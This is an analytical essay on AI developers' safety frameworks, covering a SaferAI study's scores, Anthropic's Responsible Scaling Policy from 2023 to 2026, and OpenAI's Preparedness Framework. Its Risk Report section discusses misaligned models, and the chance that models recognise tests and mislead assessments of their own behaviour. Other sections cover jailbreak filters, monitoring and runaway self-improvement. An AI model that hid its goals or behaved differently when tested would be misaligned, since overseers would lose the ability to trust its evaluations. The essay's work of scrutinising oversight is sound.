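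The process scores are almost all zero. SaferAI asked whether companies consult the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable, and whether they justify accepting more risk than other industries do. Only Google DeepMind scored above zero, getting 10 per cent on the first question for drawing on research and industry forums. The gap is telling because a company can ask a regulator what level of risk is acceptable without first solving any technical problem.

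### Limits on safeguards, and what happens if they fail

No company scores above 10 per cent for setting numerical limits for safeguards against misuse, such as a cap on successful jailbreaks. On a criterion that requires only a description in words, OpenAI scores 75 per cent for separating the aims of resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and restricting access to trusted users.

Developers are more exact about security. G42 scores 90 per cent for describing which attackers its protections must keep out at each level of capability. Google DeepMind scores 50 per cent for numerical security thresholds because it ties its capability levels to security levels from RAND, a research institute. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers are more exact in this area because security teams can borrow established practice from ordinary cybersecurity, while people building safeguards against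 AI misuse have no equivalent.

Companies also score 25 per cent or less for showing that their safeguard requirements would keep the remaining risk below their tolerance. Low scores are to be expected here, since the companies have not set out a tolerance.

Scores are higher for policies on halting development when safeguards fall short. Meta gets 75 per cent, Anthropic and xAI get 50, and the other nine get 25 or less. Scores are higher still for describing how the company makes its go/no-go decisions, meaning who decides and on what basis. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50 per cent, and six of those score 75. Most of these companies can therefore explain their procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but not how much risk would make them decide against it.

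Outsiders have little role in that procedure. Only OpenAI and G42 describe any external check on whether safeguards against misuse are good enough, and both leave it to their own discretion. None of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

### Errors in the figures

The scores above come from the study's tables because its text doesn't always match them. For example, the text lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI at 50 per cent on halting development, but the detailed table in the appendix shows OpenAI at 25 per cent and Meta at 75 per cent.

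The tables are also inconsistent. Most of the differences are small, but they change which company ranks first on risk analysis and evaluation. The main results table gives OpenAI 28 per cent and Meta 27, while the appendix gives Meta 30 and OpenAI 25. The appendix figures look right, since they match the totals calculated from its component scores at the stated weights.

A more consequential error seems to affect the study's "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The ceiling is 51 per cent overall, almost three times the median. By group of criteria, it is 75 per cent for governance, 54 for treating risks, 47 for identifying them, and only 28 for analysing and evaluating them, where the median is 17.

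Stelling and colleagues conclude from this pattern that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. But the 28 per cent appears to be the best score of a single company, not the result of combining the best commitments. In the appendix, the ceiling is 23 per cent for setting a tolerance and 48 per cent for turning it into thresholds. Weighted at 35 and 65 per cent, those give about 39 per cent for the whole group. That is still the lowest of the four, but the gap to the median doubles from 11 points to 22.

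On thresholds, too, many companies could improve a good deal by copying others. The argument that nobody has yet worked out a good practice applies much more to the tolerance itself than to the rest of the group.

### Why xAI's tolerance score fell

xAI scored 57 per cent on tolerance in SaferAI's ratings of July 2025, but 13 per cent in the study. xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version in August 2025, between the two assessments.

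The appendix explains the new score but not why it changed. xAI gets 50 per cent for describing the misuse harm that most concerns it, which is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It loses marks because it gives no such figure for loss of control, the other danger it covers. It gets nothing for process, and nothing for probability because it refers only to a "non-trivial risk" of such harm. The three scores average about 17 per cent, and 80 per cent of that is 13.

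With these weights, a company that gives no probabilities cannot score above 47 per cent on tolerance. If SaferAI used the same weights in July, it must have counted something xAI provided as a probability.

A likely explanation involves two test limits that xAI calls its "risk acceptance criteria". A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. Stelling and colleagues count these limits as risk indicators, not tolerances. If the July scorers had counted them as tolerances, that would explain much of the fall. Two details support this reading. The study lists the changes in xAI's August version that lowered its scores, and tolerance is not among the scores affected. The appendix also still praises xAI's willingness to set a quantitative tolerance as the best of any company,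 which is odd given its score of 13.

However, the evidence isn't conclusive. xAI also deleted specific capability thresholds that were in its draft, and the researchers say they keep their method fixed over time.

The stricter classification is defensible. A model that answers 1 in 20 dangerous questions might contribute to a disaster once a decade or once in ten thousand years, and xAI doesn't estimate which. But it seems harsh that the study also gives xAI no credit for a numerical limit on safeguards. How many restricted questions a model answers depends largely on how well xAI has trained it to refuse and on the filters around it. The study's example of a measurable safeguard threshold is a refusal rate above 99 per cent, and xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answered amounts to a refusal rate above 95 per cent. The appendix has a fair objection, that xAI uses one number to measure both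 the danger and the protection and never connects it to a model of how harm would occur. Still, the finding that no developer specifies a measurable safeguard limit needs an exception, or at least a footnote, for xAI.

A fall of 44 points on tolerance lowers a company's overall score by only about four points.

### Similar criticism from other reviewers

Grading safety frameworks is a recent practice. SaferAI published a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in January 2024. When Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that September, only four companies had a framework to grade. The three researchers knew of one earlier set of criteria. They proposed seven of their own, with grades from A to F, but didn't apply them.

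SaferAI issued its first ratings in October 2024, based on everything the companies had published, including research papers and test reports. In the second round, in July 2025, it rated no company's risk management better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in the first round. Campos, who founded SaferAI, said Google did good safety research but scored poorly because its policies contained few firm commitments.

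SaferAI dropped the other documents and scored only the frameworks. SaferAI argues that a framework commits a company to keep doing something, while a research paper shows what it did once. Counting every document also favoured large companies, which publish more.

In its 2024 submission to the US government, MIRI had made the central complaint that the frameworks didn't specify how much residual risk would be acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). In December 2025, the index's reviewers similarly listed measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards among the basic requirements that companies still failed to meet.

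The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), again gives Anthropic the highest grade. Anthropic leads in five of six areas, and OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail. No major lab scores above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, which also reports that some newer policies make a company's response to danger depend on what its competitors do.

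The index measures something different from the SaferAI study. OpenAI leads the index on risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with more varied outside testers. Both are strengths, but a company can have them without deciding which test result would stop a release. SaferAI's ranking also differs from that of AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that includes matters such as safety research. SaferAI gives Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent.

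SaferAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all exist largely out of concern about severe risks from AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected reviewers would be. That matters little here, because a sceptical reader can check in a few days whether each of the twelve frameworks states a probability.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The study grades documents rather than conduct, so a careless company with a well-drafted policy would score higher than a careful one that publishes little. The researchers acknowledge this, and one of their results suggests it may be a problem in practice. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five they consider to be at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Smaller developers may have better ideas, but they may also find it easier to promise to halt a dangerous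 model because they don't expect to build one soon.

The scores also don't measure whether a commitment is good. A company would get the same credit for having a capability threshold whether it set the threshold sensibly or far too high.

Scoring also took judgement. One researcher made the first pass on three of the groups and another on governance, then two more reviewed everything, and the team revised scores until few disagreements remained. This improves consistency, but readers can't tell how much the scorers disagreed at first. Some inconsistency also remained. OpenAI received 10 per cent on the probability criterion for quantifying severe harm without giving a probability, while xAI had done the same and received zero. With the same 10 per cent, xAI would have tied with OpenAI at 16 per cent on tolerance.

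SaferAI also has two interests in the result. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos also co-wrote both the study and the scheme that supplies its criteria, so SaferAI is partly grading how closely companies follow its own advice. That may partly explain G42's high marks for matching security to capability. But G42 scores just 7 per cent on tolerance. It did not put a number on acceptable risk even with SaferAI's help in drafting, which suggests that lack of awareness is not the only obstacle.

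The most serious objection is that the benchmark assumes a company can set a tolerance. The researchers describe their criteria as aspirational and accept that some of the methods may not exist yet. A developer that has thought hard about probabilities and concluded that any figure would be invented gets the same zero as one that never considered the matter. The zeros therefore don't establish that any developer was negligent in leaving the numbers out.

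Uncertainty about the probability of a disaster may explain why no company scores 100 per cent for tolerance, but nearly half the marks don't require a probability. A company can earn them by describing the outcomes it will not accept, consulting regulators or the public, and explaining any departure from the norms of other industries. The best score is still only 22 per cent, and four of the companies score 10 per cent for describing in words what they are trying to prevent.

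Developers have other reasons for avoiding fixed limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in 2025 that a company with static thresholds could lose out to competitors that go ahead with weaker safeguards. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, explaining the company's new policy in February 2026, argued that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. He has a point, since a company may be tempted to underestimate a risk to stay below a limit. Stelling and colleagues reply that the value of flexibility depends on what a framework is for. Flexible wording suits a document that helps a company learn as it goes, but works much less well in one that outsiders use to hold the company to account, which is how governments have begun to treat the frameworks.

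The scores also apply to texts that have since changed. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but version 3 replaced it before they had finished writing. They noted that version 3 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally and that the company had explained its reasons at length, but they did not rescore the policy. SaferAI does not appear to have published new scores for the 2026 frameworks.

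## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its safety framework eight times since publishing the first version in September 2023. In that version, the company promised to stop training or releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026 it has mainly promised to publish its reasons for going ahead. SaferAI gave its top overall score to version 2.2, which Anthropic published between those dates.

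### A conditional promise to stop

The 2023 policy ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL), modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one before, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the safeguards had to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

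Anthropic attached numbers to its tests, though it didn't define an acceptable level. It had to retest a model whenever the model's effective compute grew fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. A model passed only if one with six times its effective compute would probably still lack the dangerous ability. A model that passed could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still have a margin of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

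This was close to a complete pass-fail criterion for a model's abilities, with a quantity, a limit and a consequence. Its weakness was the measurement. After a year Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the results on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, and had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from other tests. In one risk area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict a buffer with any confidence.

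Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. The three days hardly matter, but the buffer is more serious because the company had promised to stay within a numerical limit that it couldn't measure. Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its compliance better.

### The rewrite of October 2024

Version 2.0 removed most of these numbers. Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule about using 1 per cent of compute to draw out a model's abilities, and extended the three-month interval to six months. The ability to replicate and survive autonomously, which had triggered stronger safeguards, became a "checkpoint" that led to further evaluation.

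SaferAI objected that the policy had lost its measurable thresholds. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) confirms this and gives the company's reasons. Anthropic's best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. The three-month deadline had also forced teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

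The last reason is the best concrete evidence that rigid rules can distort safety work. But Anthropic responded by doubling the interval, and it could have done that while still deciding in advance which test results would require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it still required models for general release to withstand intensive attempts to break their protections. It made smaller retreats in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers didn't depend on their doing so.

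On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the remaining thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

### The argument that a lone pause backfires

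Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended the unconditional promise to hold back models. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

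A pause by a careful developer backfires if it adds more risk from a rival's models than it removes from the developer's own. Suppose, using invented figures, that the careful developer's models carry a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe per year and the rival's carry 0.5 per cent. A pause then does net harm only if it pushes the rival's risk above about 0.6 per cent, which is plausible because the rival might gain customers or have less safety research to copy. If the careful developer's own models carry a 1 per cent risk, the rival's risk would have to rise above 1.5 per cent, three times its starting level. The argument that a pause would backfire therefore gets weaker as a developer's own models get more dangerous, which is when a pause would matter most. Anthropic repeats the argument in version 3.4 without estimating the risk from its own models or how much a pause would increase the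 risk from a rival's.

Any developer can also make this argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them stops. Anthropic responds by making some promises conditional on what competitors do and by pressing for rules that bind everyone.

Even if the argument is right, it justifies only the refusal to stop unilaterally. A company could still publish the level of risk it considers acceptable and announce when its models exceed it. In version 3.4, Anthropic does part of this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from competitors' models, but it doesn't define "significant".

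### The version in force

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. Its central table pairs capability thresholds with what Anthropic plans to do as a company and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the promised outcomes are in the industry column, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

The main clauses compare as follows on the four-part test.

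| Clause | Quantity | Limit | Judge | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry standard for weapons risk | Increase in the likelihood of catastrophic harm | "Significantly", undefined | Ideally, third parties | Nothing, since it is a recommendation |
| Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse | Robustness | At least that of its first such filters | Anthropic | None stated |
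| Risk Reports | Time between reports | 3 to 6 months | Anyone | None stated, but the gap is visible |
| Automated AI research | Rate of AI progress | Double the baseline | Anthropic | Crossing it triggers extra safeguards and, in some cases, outside review |
| Delay when in the lead | Strength of the argument that risk is contained | "Strong", undefined | Anthropic | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |

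Under the industry standard for weapons that a science graduate could make with AI help, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic defines neither "strong" nor "significantly", and concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation.

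Anthropic's own plan for the same danger is more concrete. The company will keep filters at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, the AI systems it trained to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could fail to meet this minimum, and an outsider with access to both sets of filters could test whether the current ones meet it. But the minimum is based on what Anthropic had already built, and the policy doesn't connect it to any amount of remaining risk. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard here as well, but doesn't guarantee it because attackers adapt.

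The company also sets itself public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to find jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal had a quantity, a limit and a method, although Anthropic assessed the result itself. The goal did not affect whether a model could be released, and Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments".

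### Who decides, and who checks

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. For each danger, the company must present its evidence about what the models can do, describe its safeguards, and assess the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds in its table and whether it meets the matching industry standards. The report then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Later reports must account for changes in safeguards and for missed Roadmap goals.

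The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk.

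A finding of high risk wouldn't automatically stop a release. If Anthropic concluded that AI systems like its own posed a high risk across the industry, it could still go ahead if it explained the benefits, compared itself with competitors, described its efforts to warn the public, and won the approval of the board and the Trust. These are real obstacles, particularly if the Trust is willing to refuse, but the policy doesn't specify a level of risk at which the Trust should do so.

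The policy requires outside review only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. At least one external reviewer must then see the unredacted report. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, although the Trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. They may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information, but they can't block anything.

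In version 3.4 Anthropic also keeps the roughly annual third-party review from version 2.2, which still covers only procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes".

### The one numerical threshold

The policy's clearest numerical threshold is for AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It will also consider it met if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. This second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much AI help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

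Doubling a rate of growth is a bigger change than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by 3 × 3, or ninefold. At double the rate, a single year brings two years of growth:

9 × 9 = 81.

Effective compute would grow 81-fold, rather than the 18-fold that doubling the ninefold gain would give. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because progress also depends on other inputs such as computing power.

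Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice. In version 3.0, it was the point at which a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that this meant progress in AI, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI but AI keeps it steady, AI has doubled the pace relative to what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic excluded these cases because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

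Anthropic published its reasons for the change, and they are sensible. But the company was already close to the threshold when it made the change. The change took effect on 8 July, and an outside evaluator later assessed whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold as of 15 July.

That evaluator was METR, which spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capabilities index had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

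An estimate of 1.9 with that much uncertainty doesn't settle whether the true figure has reached two. The policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic should compare the threshold with its best guess or with the pessimistic end of its range, and informed people reached different conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

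Anthropic soon agreed, though on different grounds. On 10 November 2026 it amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to state that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had judged in the documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision. He points out that it makes sense to take expected progress into account, because by the time test scores reveal an acceleration, the research that caused it is over. It also makes the decision harder to check, since readers can't see the forecasts.

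Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems search for problems, and systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals. It must publish its progress and submit it to outside review. None of this requires a pause, because the doubling is a capability threshold and not a risk tolerance. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, before the November decision, the company was considering a further update to the policy to preserve human control over frontier model development.

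### When Anthropic still promises to delay

A model that reaches the threshold also counts as "highly capable", the term that activates the commitments in the policy's Appendix A. The firmest commitment applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

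A second commitment applies if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary until it does.

Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards. The collective-action argument describes this situation, which is probably also the most likely one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix, which leaves the choice with the company.

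The first promise will also rarely apply if the race stays close. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to chief executive Dario Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With rivals that close, it would be hard to find clear evidence that none of them will soon catch up.

### How a Risk Report arrives at "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend, bases its assessment on eight claims. Some are about the assessed models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Others are about safeguards, and one is that Anthropic has considered the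 right threats.

The branch about hidden, pervasive misalignment shows how the claims combine. Anthropic considers such misalignment "very unlikely", and offers four supporting arguments:

- its experience with earlier models makes the problem unlikely;
- its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour make it somewhat unlikely;
- the training that these particular models received makes it somewhat unlikely;
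- its assessment of the models' behaviour makes it unlikely.

If the problem exists anyway, the company thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The arguments may not be independent. If models can recognise tests, they could mislead the assessment of their own behaviour, and earlier models could have done the same. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its analysis.

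The words also cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 per cent. The chance that the problem exists and gets past the safeguards is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 1 in 125. A reader who takes them to mean 0.1 and 80 per cent gets 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The first figure is forty times the second, and either reader could call the result low. Version 3.4 doesn't require Anthropic to put numbers on these words or to specify a finding that would change its verdict.

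One part of the August report did face a test of this kind. Anthropic judged that AI was accelerating progress by less than a factor of two, and that the risk from automated research was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk was low but calls it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by that date.

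So even if Anthropic was wrong about the threshold, METR would have kept the verdict of "low", which means that the policy's only precise number did not determine the assessment of risk. The verdict may well be correct, since a model can speed up research without being likely to cause a disaster.

The review itself counts in Anthropic's favour. Because the company didn't yet consider its models highly capable, the policy required no outside review unless the Trust had asked for one. But Anthropic gave METR extensive access, and METR published its disagreement. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

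### Defenders and critics

Holden Karnofsky defended version 3.0 in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but argued that it never really had been. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

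He is right that the old commitment to pause was weaker than it looked. But to avoid pausing, Anthropic had to rewrite its policy publicly and explain the change to staff and critics, and the prospect of that embarrassment is much of what makes a company keep a voluntary promise. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can usually go ahead without rewriting the policy.

The research institute GovAI takes a middle position. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Roadmap and Risk Reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep. It worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports.

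Others see the change as part of a pattern. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, included the loss of the unilateral commitments in a list of Anthropic's failings, alongside its spending on automated research and a draft bill that would override parts of state law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes Amodei's reply, which listed costly decisions that favored safety, such as delaying the release of Mythos and supporting California's AI safety law. These examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but they don't address the complaint that, under version 3, outsiders can no longer tell from the policy when the company would do so.

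Mowshowitz has a deeper disagreement with Amodei. He thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. He doubts they can, so he considers even the best current practice badly inadequate. Someone who shares that view would gain little from a more precise policy unless its limits were also much stricter.

### What Amodei's essays add

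In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of progress.

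The proposal would add an independent judge and a power to stop models, both of which Anthropic's own policy lacks. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that an agency such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would also set capability thresholds. Models that crossed them could not go ahead unless their safety improved to match. Amodei proposes no values for these thresholds.

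He does propose a number for self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. A regulator with access to the company's records could check this fairly easily, once someone had defined "much more capable". Because the rule sets a waiting period instead of a risk limit, nobody would have to estimate the probability of a disaster.

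Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur, Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training, and no incident prompted the decision. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The delay is a sacrifice in a close race, and Anthropic made it without holding the lead that would have obliged it to delay under Appendix A. Other developers can't tell from this delay when Anthropic would delay again.

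Amodei still opposes a general pause because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This restores a promise to stop that doesn't depend on what competitors do, though the only test is what Anthropic's leaders believe.

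## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework

Unlike Anthropic, which now mainly promises to explain its decisions, OpenAI still promises to hold dangerous models back. OpenAI's two safety frameworks each prohibit releasing a model while the risk of severe harm is too high, but neither defines what level of risk is too high. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did set a limit on test ratings, but the company later decided that the tests measured the wrong thing.

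### The 2023 limit

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both without and with safeguards, in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could deploy a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or lower. It could continue developing a model only if none of those ratings was critical, except for work that made the model safer.

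In biology, for example, a model was a medium risk if it helped existing experts make a known weapon. It was a high risk if it gave that ability to someone who had taken an introductory university course. OpenAI could release a high-risk model only if safeguards lowered its rating to medium.

This rule had nearly everything a pass-fail criterion needs. It used the model's rating as the measure, set the limit at medium, and barred the release of any model rated higher. Staff would determine the rating by running the same tests on the model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership would decide, the board could overrule it, and independent auditors would check the test results.

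The boundaries between ratings were much less exact. OpenAI described them in words, called them speculative, and printed "X%" in place of most test results in its sample scorecard. A medium rating measured what a model could still do, not how likely it was to cause harm.

The testing method was a bigger problem because it measured a model's capabilities, which safeguards such as monitoring and user checks don't change. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that restricting a model to trusted parties might bring its rating back to medium, but a capability test would give the same result no matter who had access.

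### "Sufficiently minimize"

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this method, which the company now called "flawed". OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings and kept two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open an unprecedented route. Safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. Safeguards for a Critical model must also do so during development.

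The new method makes more sense because OpenAI first tests what the model can do without safeguards, then judges the safeguards separately, with a measure and an effectiveness threshold for each. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published when the framework came out, praised the clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but pointed out that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, which makes the framework "not much of a commitment" in practice.

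That criticism is right. To "minimize" a risk would mean making it as small as possible, which a developer could always do by not releasing the model. "Sufficiently" implies a limit, but OpenAI doesn't say what the limit is. British safety law uses a similarly loose phrase, "as low as reasonably practicable", but a court can at least ask whether the next safety measure would cost grossly more than it was worth. OpenAI doesn't specify what to weigh the remaining risk against.

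An appendix lists measures of safeguards, including how much effort testers need to break them, how reliably monitors detect harmful use, and how quickly staff fix a new jailbreak. These measures could be turned into firm criteria. For example, OpenAI could easily fail a rule such as "staff fix every known jailbreak within 24 hours". But it gives no values for any of the measures and warns readers not to treat the examples as a checklist.

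OpenAI could have fixed the method and still set a limit on how good the result had to be, since its objection to the old tests didn't require dropping that limit.

Some thresholds also became easier to reach, and others harder. In 2023, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In version 2, it needs to do this only in many well-protected critical systems, so a model becomes Critical sooner. In biology, a model that enabled anyone at all to make a known weapon was Critical in 2023, but version 2 dropped that criterion. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported critics' objection that testing for the ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

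Version 2 does contain one numerical threshold. A model is Critical for AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. A superhuman AI researcher would also count as Critical. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace, so OpenAI's takes much longer to reach. Once a model reaches it, however, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to pause at its own threshold.

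### Who decides what is sufficient

Staff first write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report covering the routes to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is, in OpenAI's words, "safe enough to deploy".

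The committee can declare itself confident in the safeguards, ask for more evidence, or find them inadequate and recommend changes. It should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the committee's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the committee. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

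The board's power is a real check, but the directors have no more of a standard to apply than the committee does. If the chief executive accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, a director who thought that was too high could not point to anything in the framework that the decision violated.

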